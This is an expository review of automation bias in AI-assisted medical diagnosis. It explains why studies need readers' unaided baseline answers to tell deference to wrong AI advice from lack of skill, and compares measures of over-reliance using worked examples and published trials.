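# Separating diagnostic skill from automation bias: baseline performance in studies of AI-assisted diagnosis

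## Automation bias in diagnosis and the problem of telling it from lack of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output while giving too little weight to evidence against it. In medicine, the output is usually a suggested diagnosis, a risk score or a mark on an image, and the evidence against it is in the image or case notes the clinician has open. Researchers study this bias by giving clinicians AI advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. The person making the diagnosis in such a study, whether a physician, radiographer or student, is called the reader.

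Many of these studies also record each reader's baseline performance, meaning how well they do without AI. Researchers use it to work out what the AI changed, and sometimes to predict which readers will rely on the AI too much. A wrong answer given with AI can be hard to interpret, because the reader may not have known the diagnosis, or may have known it but deferred to the AI.

### Two kinds of error, first described in cockpits

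The idea of automation bias comes from research on flight automation in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a reader accepts a wrong suggested diagnosis. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a reader passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked.

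People miss things without automation too, so an omission counts as automation bias only if the person would have caught the problem alone. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka tested this with 80 students on a simulated flight task. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events. Skitka told them that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The monitor gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The monitor also issued six false directives, and these students followed 3.92 of them on average. Students with the monitor still gave more correct responses in total,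 about 89 against 84, because the monitor was right most of the time.

The inference is sound because of that 0.18. Almost anyone can read a gauge, so when students with a monitor miss one, the monitor is the likely reason. We can't assume the same in diagnosis, because many readers would miss a faint tumour with or without software. A count of missed tumours includes both those readers and the ones whom the software made less vigilant.

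Medical researchers have nonetheless found omission errors by making the same comparison. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Sánchez treats the result only as a signal because the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar pattern outside imaging. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that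 the bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnostics, though its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

### Over-reliance, trust and anchoring

Health researchers often treat automation bias and over-reliance as the same thing. In their systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) define the bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. It is useful to separate the two when designing a study. Over-reliance is following AI advice more than is warranted, which many studies measure as following wrong advice. Automation bias is one possible cause. Lack of skill is another, since a reader who cannot see what is wrong with a suggestion has little reason to reject it.

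Some apparent over-reliance is sensible. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their own work with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers learn from experience that unmarked areas rarely hold a cancer, so a reader with limited time may reasonably search them less. That reader will then miss the occasional cancer that the software also missed. Alberdi and colleagues call this normative reliance. They add that computer support can also cause errors without any reliance. For example, a reader may dismiss a correct mark because it sits in a cluster of obviously false ones, and so do worse on that case than they would have without the software.

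People's trust in a tool matches their behaviour less often than one might expect. In the mammography work, readers showed signs of automation bias even though they reported mistrusting the tool. The students in Skitka's study estimated that the monitor's directives were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the false ones. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what readers do with wrong advice.

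Anchoring is the habit of giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied it alongside automation bias in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. Rosbach and colleagues count this influence as a facet of automation bias. But anchoring can also lead clinicians to reject a correct suggestion, if they settle on a diagnosis before seeing it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 reasoned no better than physicians without it. The trial's investigators offered this kind of anchoring as one explanation, but did not test it.

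### How a typical experiment runs

The experimenter collects cases whose correct answers are known and pairs each with a piece of AI advice, some of it wrong. Most of the evidence about bias comes from the cases with wrong advice, because when the advice is right, a reader who thinks and a reader who merely copies both do well. The errors may come from a working system, or the experimenter may plant them. In the best-known mammography experiment, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions on the first ten mammograms were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong; for very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Both figures in each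 pair come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so they cannot show how many of those mammograms the same radiologists would have misjudged by themselves.

To tell automation bias from lack of skill, the experimenter also needs answers given without AI, either from the same readers or from a comparison group. The experimenter may collect these unaided answers minutes before the assisted ones, or weeks before or after them, and the choice of order also affects the results.

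Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the quickest arrangement. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. For each question, the physician chose an answer alone, saw a language model's answer with passages from the sources it cited, rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and then kept or changed the original choice. Across the 736 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones; 498 answers were right both times and 105 were wrong both times.

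### Two readers and one wrong answer

Suppose a photograph shows a melanoma, but the AI wrongly suggests a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look similar. Two readers see the suggestion and both submit "seborrhoeic keratosis", so their AI-assisted answers are identical.

Reader A correctly wrote "melanoma" before seeing the AI's suggestion, then switched to the AI's incorrect answer. Reader B had already written "seborrhoeic keratosis", so the AI agreed with his mistake. A's error is a harmful switch, a change from a correct unaided answer to an incorrect one after AI advice, which is what one would expect from automation bias. B's error shows a gap in his knowledge of dermatology, but not how he treats advice, and he might be the most sceptical reader in the study. A study can distinguish these two errors only if it records the readers' unaided answers.

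The same ambiguity affects omissions. If the AI leaves a tumour unmarked and two readers both report a normal scan, one may have searched less carefully because there was no mark, while the other could not have found the tumour anyway.

The counts that Chanda and colleagues report show why a study needs physicians' unaided answers. Those answers were wrong in 215 decisions, and the AI was right in 171 of these and wrong in the other 44. The AI was also wrong in 48 decisions where the physician had been right, so it gave wrong advice in 92 decisions. After that advice, the physicians' final answers were wrong in 61 of the 92. In 17 of the 61, the physician had given up a correct answer, and in the other 44 the physician had been wrong before seeing the AI's answer. A study that recorded only the assisted answers would have counted 61 failures to resist wrong advice, and its data could not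 have shown that fewer than three in ten were reversals of a correct answer.

In their review, Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by these reversals, which they called negative consultations. Rosbach and colleagues adopted the measure because it separates the bias from other errors of thought, and found a rate of about 7% among their pathologists. The measure is a sound starting point, but it misses some readers who are a mixture of A and B. A reader who first writes "basal cell carcinoma" and then switches to the AI's "seborrhoeic keratosis" has missed the diagnosis and also deferred to the AI, but isn't counted because the first answer was already wrong. The measure can also count changes of mind that had nothing to do with the advice. In the dermatology study, physicians overturned 23 right answers, 17 after wrong advice and six after the AI had given the correct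 answer. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the AI's effect from the effect of thinking again.

### Two things called an intervention

Investigators often divide a study into pre-intervention and post-intervention phases. In this literature, the intervention may be the AI itself or a measure meant to make people less biased in using AI, and each requires a different baseline.

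Chanda and colleagues use "intervention" to mean access to AI, and their "intervention step" is the moment when the model's answer appears. Before that step, the reader has the case but no advice, so the baseline measures skill alone and cannot reflect automation bias.

In a later experiment, Skitka tested training and prompts with 144 students, who flew the simulated task alone or in pairs with an automated monitor. Some received the usual instruction that they could check the monitor's directives, some were told that they must check them, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six false directives, compared with 3.84 for those given the usual instruction. The order to check and the "Verify" prompt had no detectable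 effect, and nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors.

A study of whether an intervention reduces automation bias needs baseline measurements of both readers' skill, from unaided answers, and their existing bias, from assisted answers that include cases where the AI's advice is wrong. Skitka could omit the skill measurement because reading a gauge takes so little skill, but in diagnosis the omission would be serious. Suppose that a course on the pitfalls of AI uses skin lesions as its worked examples. Readers may get better at recognising melanoma and therefore catch more of the AI's mistakes, which would look like a reduction in bias even if their bias had not changed. Without the assisted baseline, investigators don't know how much bias readers had before the course and have to rely on a comparison group that did not take it.

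Sánchez describes a recent trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. The investigators randomly assigned them to receive either unaltered suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Physicians who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately, so the training did not make them immune to bad advice. Because the investigators varied only the quality of the advice and had no untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show how much the training helped, if at all.

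### Different causes, different remedies

Reader B needs clinical teaching with more melanomas, more lookalikes, and feedback on each. A course about automation bias might make him warier of the AI, but it would not make him better at telling the two lesions apart. Sánchez notes that knowledge gaps and cognitive biases contribute to diagnostic error to a similar degree, and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a given group of readers is mostly As or mostly Bs.

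Reader A already knew the answer, so the promising changes for her are to how the advice appears and how she checks it. In the dermatology study, physicians who judged that a citation supported the AI's wrong answer abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions, against 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small and the researchers did not experimentally vary the citations, but the difference is a reason to examine what the screen presents as evidence. The effort needed to disagree may matter too. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions on an annotation task when doing so took extra work.

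Even when the problem is clearly in how readers use the AI, the remedy depends on the mechanism. Alberdi and colleagues consider requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's marks. This could help readers who have stopped searching the image properly, but it may do nothing for those who search well and now need stronger signs of cancer before acting on anything the software has not marked. The extra step also takes time, which could make a hurried search worse.

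## Why performance before AI is expected to predict over-reliance

Researchers often expect the readers who do worst without AI to follow it most, including when it is wrong. They may do so for reasons other than bias. A weak reader may be unable to see what is wrong with a suggestion, may doubt their own answer, or may have realised that the AI is right more often than they are. One could also expect the opposite, because skilled readers can be careless or too sure of themselves.

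### Why weaker readers may follow more

Much of diagnostic skill is noticing what does not fit a suggested diagnosis. A radiologist who knows that colleagues often miss disease at the top of the lungs will look there even if the AI suggests another diagnosis. A less experienced doctor may not notice any evidence against the AI's suggestion.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Both groups rated the incorrect advice as poorer than the correct advice, but radiologists' ratings dropped about two and a half times as much.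 Of the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both cases with incorrect advice, compared with 28% of radiologists.

These results fit the idea that skill gives physicians the evidence to reject bad advice, but they suggest that this evidence is not always enough. The gap in accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect advice was about as large for radiologists as for the other physicians, even though radiologists were better at recognising the poor advice. The experiment did not collect answers made without advice, so the 42% and the 28% include physicians who would have missed both diagnoses anyway. Gaube and colleagues found that many susceptible physicians had fairly high overall accuracy, but that accuracy is a poor guide to skill, because a physician who copied every suggestion would have scored six out of eight.

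Low confidence is another way weak performance can lead to over-reliance, because a reader who is unsure of an answer needs less persuasion to abandon it. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, one of which found that more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow incorrect advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* draws the same conclusion from older research on automation. Baseline performance can predict over-reliance through confidence only if readers have some idea of how good they are, since a poor reader who is always certain will resist the AI as firmly as an excellent reader who is always certain.

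People can make poor decisions even when their confidence matches their accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) examines what happens when people learn to match the two.

When a person and an AI disagree, it is rational to side with whichever is more confident. The training reduced errors on cases where the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but substantially increased them where it did not, such as when the AI was confident and wrong. Better calibration cannot eliminate these cases, because even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong one time in ten when it is 90% confident.

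Weaker readers also tend to have more to gain from advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an AI's information to a person as how much that person's decisions would improve if they combined it perfectly with what they already knew. An expert who already has most of the relevant information can gain little. The model then subtracts a penalty for using the advice badly, and AI makes decisions worse whenever the penalty is larger than the potential gain. A weak reader who follows the AI because there is much to gain is not making a mistake.

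### Why stronger readers may be caught out

Diagnostic skill helps only if the reader uses it. In research on automation, *complacency* means checking a system less closely than one should. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it. A radiologist with a long list of scans may therefore only glance at those the AI marks as normal and miss a tumour they would easily have found in a quiet test session.

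Overconfidence could add to this if experts assume that they would notice any mistake the AI made, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, people with high expertise are the most reluctant to use algorithmic advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that people in general rarely changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them, across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Experts who resist advice in this way seldom switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but they lose accuracy by keeping wrong answers that the AI could have corrected.

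The most direct evidence that AI can harm skilled readers more than less skilled ones comes from mammography. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo et al., 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms twice, once with software that marked suspicious areas and once without. The original investigators had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues measured each reader's unaided skill as the share of cancers recalled for further tests minus the share of normal cases recalled. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most skilled readers' rate for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points.

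That second figure rests on only six readers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. They also selected the top six using the same unaided readings they compared with the assisted ones, so some of the drop could come from readers who had been lucky the first time. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much because they found no significant correlation between readers' skill scores and the share of cancers they caught, but with so few readers, luck remains a real possibility.

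The wider literature does not settle which expectation is right. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. In five, experts followed the AI less often than non-experts did, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Most studies in the review defined expertise by years of experience or level of training, which are only rough substitutes for measured baseline performance.

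### When deferring is the better bet

Suppose a reader has to decide whether a disease is present, and an AI gives its own answer. The AI is right in 85% of cases and the reader in 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the reader gets wrong than on others. If they disagree, whose answer should the reader submit?

When there are only two possible answers and the reader and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. In 1,000 cases, the reader is wrong in 300, and the AI is right in 85% of those, or 255. The reader is right in the other 700, and the AI is wrong in 15% of those, or 105. They therefore disagree in 360 cases, and the AI is right in 255 of them, or 71%, so a reader with no other information should defer to the AI.

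A second reader, who is right in 90% of cases, gets 100 cases wrong and 900 right. The AI is right in 85 of the 100 cases this reader gets wrong, and wrong in 135 of the 900 the reader gets right. They therefore disagree in 220 cases, and the AI is right in 85 of those, or 39%. When they disagree, this reader should normally keep their own answer, even though the AI is as accurate as before.

In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a* and the reader's is *r*, the probability that the AI is right when they disagree is:

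*a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *a*)]

This probability is one half when the reader and the AI are equally accurate, so when they disagree, whichever is right more often is always more likely to be correct. A reader can do better by considering each case separately. Someone who is right 70% of the time overall may be nearly certain about a few cases, and should keep their own diagnosis in those if the certainty is justified and the AI is no more reliable there than usual.

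If both readers always choose the answer more likely to be right when they disagree with the AI, the weaker reader always defers and the stronger reader never does. The AI gives wrong advice in 150 of the 1,000 cases. The weaker reader gets all 150 wrong, including 105 that they had right at first. The stronger reader gets only 15 wrong, all of which they would have missed without the AI. A researcher who plotted baseline performance against errors on wrong-advice cases would find a very strong relationship, even though each reader had made the best use of what they knew.

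A reader's skill determines how much reliance on AI is too much, so researchers cannot simply adjust for skill and then ignore it. For example, always deferring to an AI that is 85% accurate raises a weaker reader's accuracy from 70% to 85% but lowers a stronger reader's from 90% to 85%. Researchers therefore need to know how well each reader performs alone to judge whether this deference is sensible or excessive.

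### When the reader and the AI make the same mistakes

In diagnosis, it is often a poor assumption that people and software make errors independently, because some cases, such as faint tumours, are hard for both. In the mammography experiment, the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. Without the software, the less skilled readers caught 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the harder ones.

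The table gives counts per 1,000 cases for the two-choice example if the reader and the AI are each as accurate as before but are wrong together more often than expected by chance.

| Reader's accuracy | Errors | Both wrong | Only AI right | Only reader right | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | Independent | 45 | 255 | 105 | 71% |
| 70% | Correlated | 100 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
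| 90% | Independent | 15 | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 90% | Correlated | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Correlated errors make disagreements less common and more one-sided. They don't change which of the two, reader or AI, is right more often when they disagree, because each additional shared error removes one case from both of the middle columns. The AI still gets 150 more cases right than the weaker reader, and the stronger reader still gets 50 more right than the AI. At the extreme, the weaker reader misses every case that the AI misses, so the AI is right in every disagreement with that reader.

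Shared errors also limit what good judgement can achieve, because choosing between two answers doesn't help when both are wrong. If the weaker reader picked the right answer in every disagreement, they would be correct in 955 cases with independent errors, but in only 900 with the correlated errors in the table.

Correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. When the weaker reader and the AI agree, their answer is right 93% of the time if their errors are independent, and 87% of the time in the correlated example. Amin and colleagues study people who overlook the correlation, a mistake they call correlation neglect. A physician might reach a diagnosis from a blood test, see the AI suggest the same diagnosis, and become more confident without realising that the AI relied on the same test. In the model, counting the same evidence twice in this way can make a weak AI harmful even when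 its advice contains useful information. Amin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

### Relative accuracy and complementary errors

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (*NEJM AI*, 2026) argue that the right response to AI advice depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI are relative to each other, and on how complementary their errors are, meaning how often each is right where the other is wrong. They divide the possibilities into four zones and criticise the trial by Qazi and colleagues of physicians trained in AI literacy. If their argument is right, counting how often clinicians follow wrong advice is not enough to show that they rely on AI too much.

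The two-choice example shows why both quantities matter. If errors are independent, the weaker reader gains 15 percentage points by always deferring to the AI, and could gain up to another 10.5 by recognising which disagreements the AI has got wrong, so examining them is worth the reader's time. If the reader misses everything the AI misses, there is nothing to gain beyond deferring, and examining the disagreements can only lower the reader's accuracy.

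If the AI's errors are independent of the stronger reader's, the AI is right in 85 of the 100 cases that the reader gets wrong, which makes it useful as a prompt to look again. Always deferring to it would still be a mistake. If the AI instead gets all 100 of those cases wrong, it cannot correct any of the reader's errors, and the reader would do best to ignore it.

Amin and colleagues reach a similar position more formally. Their model allows for cases where AI improves a person's decisions, where it worsens them, where the two together outperform either alone, and where the task is best left to the AI. The outcome depends on how capable the AI is, how much its information overlaps with the person's, and how well the person combines the AI's information with their own.

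AI has been getting more accurate relative to physicians. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* covers a 2026 paper in *Science* in which a language model did better than physicians on reasoning tasks, though imaging and bedside assessment remained harder for such systems. Medical Economics describes an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* that takes the case for deference further, arguing that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* notes that the essay's writers include the chief executive of a health-AI company and the founder of a venture capital firm, so some of them may have a commercial interest in the conclusion. But epocrates reports that the essay draws on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding AI improved results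 when the people had outperformed the model.

A reader's baseline accuracy means little without the AI's accuracy on the same cases. A resident who scores 75% should usually defer to an AI that scores 85% but not to one that scores 65%. The AI's published accuracy is a poor substitute, because the study's cases may be much harder than those in the original evaluation, or the experimenter may have deliberately added errors to the AI's output.

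### Advice that the reader could have caught

Deferring to the AI may help a reader on average, but following wrong advice is still a failure if the reader could have seen that it was wrong.

Philosophers have a version of this dispute. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users should treat an AI's output as one strong reason among others. The opposing argument is that users should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a source that reliably outperforms them, because mixing in their less reliable judgement risks making them less accurate. On Lange's view, users should still defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but they should reconsider if the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that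 the system plausibly did not consider.

In the example, the weaker reader who always defers gives up 105 correct answers. Suppose that in 35 of those cases the AI's advice contradicts something in the patient's notes. A reader who checks the notes and keeps their own answer in those 35 cases, while deferring in every other disagreement, gets 885 cases right. Always deferring gets 850 right, which is much better than the 700 from never deferring, but it loses 35 correct answers that a simple check of the notes would have saved.

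UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an article in which the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. This accountability gives clinicians a reason to check AI advice against what they know about the patient, but not to overrule a more accurate AI, because being accountable does not make their own diagnosis more likely to be right.

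How visible an error is depends partly on the reader. A dermatologist may see at once that a suggested diagnosis does not fit a lesion, while a student looking at the same photograph has no grounds for doubt. Other errors take much less expertise to catch. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) recounts a case from the Qazi trial in which the AI supported its wrong diagnosis with a muscle activity test result that the physicians had never been given. Any physician who looked for the result could have found that it was missing. Planted errors of this kind make it easier to detect a failure to check, because a reader can notice them without knowing the correct diagnosis.

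## Choosing a measure of over-reliance

Researchers who have both unaided and assisted answers must still choose how to score them, and that choice can determine which readers appear biased. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found no agreed measure of reliance. Ten experiments used final answers alone, ten also used the answers people gave before the advice, and two used an approach called technology dominance.

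Most of the disagreement concerns cases where the AI's advice is wrong, which can end in four ways. If the reader's unaided answer was right, the reader either keeps it or changes to a wrong one, which is a harmful switch. If the unaided answer was wrong, the reader either corrects it or stays wrong.

### Two groups that treat wrong advice alike

Suppose two groups of readers each see 100 cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. Without AI, the stronger group is right on 90 of them and the weaker group on 60. After seeing the advice, both groups give up 30% of their correct answers and correct none of their wrong ones. The stronger group loses 27 correct answers and keeps 63, while the weaker group loses 18 and keeps 42.

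| Measure | Formula | Stronger group | Weaker group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on wrong-advice cases | (kept + recovered) / all wrong-advice cases | 63% | 42% |
| Agreement with wrong advice, if there are only two possible answers | final answers matching the AI / all wrong-advice cases | 37% | 58% |
| Harmful switches per case | lost / all wrong-advice cases | 27% | 18% |
| Harmful switches per initially correct answer | lost / (kept + lost) | 30% | 30% |

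The weaker group looks more biased if we measure accuracy or agreement, while the stronger group looks more biased if we measure harmful switches per case. The two groups have the same number of harmful switches per correct answer because the example was set up that way.

Accuracy on wrong-advice cases is easy to collect because it needs only assisted answers, and it shows how well readers perform when the AI fails. But it is a poor measure of bias because it also counts errors readers would have made without the AI, which account for 40 of the weaker group's 58 errors.

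Agreement with incorrect advice has the same fault. When there are only two possible answers, it equals the error rate. When there are more, a reader can be wrong without matching the AI, so agreement also depends on which mistakes readers make. In the example, it could be from 27% to 37% in the stronger group and from 18% to 58% in the weaker one. Some studies calculate agreement over all cases, including those with correct advice. This is even less informative, because a perfect reader would agree with an 80% accurate AI 80% of the time.

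The number of harmful switches per case measures the damage that wrong advice does, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to use a tool. But a switch is harmful only if the reader's first answer was right, so a group that was initially wrong on every case would have no harmful switches, even if it always followed the AI.

Dividing by initially correct answers removes that advantage, and of these four measures it is the best starting point for a study of automation bias. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out several other measures, including the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which a person changes to the AI's answer. The switch fraction counts corrected mistakes and harmful switches in the same way. A related measure, accuracy after initial disagreement, accounts for whether the final answer is right, but it combines cases where the person should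 have switched with cases where they should not have.

Numerical answers need a different measure. If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has moved half of the way. Researchers call this proportion the weight of advice:

|final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

It measures how far the advice moved someone, but not whether the move was an improvement.

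### The technology dominance ratios

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, use "technological dominance" for the influence that an AI system has on human decisions, whether good or bad. For the bad side, they compare how often readers lose correct answers to wrong advice with how often they keep them. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, give the formula as an odds ratio:

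automation-bias ratio = [lost / (*N* − lost)] × [(*N* − kept) / kept]

Here *N* is the number of cases in the whole study, including those with correct advice. A second ratio covers readers who start with a wrong answer and then see correct advice. They can accept the correction or refuse it:

algorithmic-aversion ratio = [refused / (*N* − refused)] × [(*N* − accepted) / accepted]

Campagner and colleagues now call this second ratio self-anchoring bias.

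The paper interprets an automation-bias ratio near or below 1 as no significant indication of bias. That standard is very lenient, because the ratio equals 1 when readers lose as many correct answers as they keep, which means they abandon half of their correct answers. The paper equates a ratio of 1 with readers keeping none of their correct answers, but by its own formula the ratio would then be infinite.

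The ratio also depends on how many correct-advice cases the study includes. If the study in the example consists only of the 100 wrong-advice cases, the ratios are 0.22 for the stronger group and 0.30 for the weaker one. Adding 900 cases with correct advice changes the ratios to 0.41 and 0.42, although neither group has changed how it responds to wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues prefer the ratio partly because it uses the whole sample, which they expect to reduce uncertainty. But the added cases contain no information about what readers do with wrong advice, so they seem unlikely to make the estimate of bias more trustworthy.

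Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, applied these ratios to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. The participants classified the eardrums in 21 photographs as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind them without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with made-up AI probabilities that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

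The three images with wrong AI advice produced 777 pairs of answers, one without AI and one with it. Participants were right without AI in 322 pairs. With AI, they kept 148 of those correct answers and changed 174 (54%) to wrong ones. Of the 455 answers that were wrong without AI, they corrected 44 and were still wrong in 411. The automation-bias ratio was 1.2.

The results by experience show how much the choice of measure matters:

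| Clinical experience | Accuracy on wrong-advice images, unaided | With AI | Fall in points | Automation-bias ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 1.4 |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | 16 | 1.2 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 1.1 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 0.9 |

The most experienced physicians had the largest fall in accuracy but the lowest ratio, because they started with more correct answers and lost a smaller share of them. Hedman and colleagues conclude that incorrect suggestions did not mislead this group. Their own figures contradict this, since a ratio of 0.9 means that these physicians lost nearly half of their correct answers.

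### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A reader who ignores the AI completely will never make a harmful switch because of it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a pair of measures in 2023, whose definitions *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

relative self-reliance = kept / (kept + lost)

relative AI reliance = accepted / (accepted + refused)

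Relative self-reliance is the share of correct answers that readers keep when the advice is wrong. It is 70% for both groups in the example, and it contains the same information as harmful switches per correct answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong answers that readers correct when the advice is right. Ideal readers would score 100% on both.

One experiment that Campagner and colleagues analysed shows why the second measure is needed. Twelve radiologists classified knee scans, first alone, with 79% accuracy, and then with a simulated AI that was 80% accurate. Their automation-bias ratio was only 0.02, so they almost never gave up a correct answer. But their self-anchoring ratio was 6.94, which means they refused correct advice about six times as often as they accepted it. Counting only harmful switches would have made these radiologists look nearly perfect, even though the AI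 hardly helped them.

In the eardrum study, the two measures together suggest that participants could barely tell good advice from bad. They gave up 54% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected 51% of their wrong answers when it was right. The 51% figure is less certain than the 54%, because the published counts imply that participants with AI were right on 78% of the images where its advice was correct, but the paper reports 83%. They may therefore have corrected more of their wrong answers than the counts show.

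Combining the two measures into one score can hide what an intervention did. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to improve the combined score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it and got the right answer 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people distinguish right advice from wrong.

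An intervention can also raise one measure and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their own mistakes than people who saw explanations based on features of the case. But when the AI was wrong, they kept fewer of their correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong.

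### The PulmoFoundation trial

A trial of a lung pathology model called PulmoFoundation shows how far agreement with the AI can overstate harmful switching. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, recruited four senior and four junior pathologists from one hospital. Each pathologist read the same 658 cases twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the model's predicted diagnosis shown and once without it. Half began with the AI and half without it. Across the 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it.

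The model was wrong on 15 cases, which gave 120 observations with wrong advice across the eight pathologists. The assisted diagnosis matched the model's wrong prediction in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was also wrong, and only 12 were changes from a correct unaided diagnosis to an incorrect assisted one. The 77.5% rate alone could therefore make automation bias look more severe than it was.

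| Task | Matched the AI's wrong prediction | Of these, also wrong unaided | Harmful switches | Correct unaided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Primary or metastatic tumour | 11 of 24 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Benign or malignant | 12 of 16 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Type of lung cancer | 22 of 24 | 18 | 4 | 6 |
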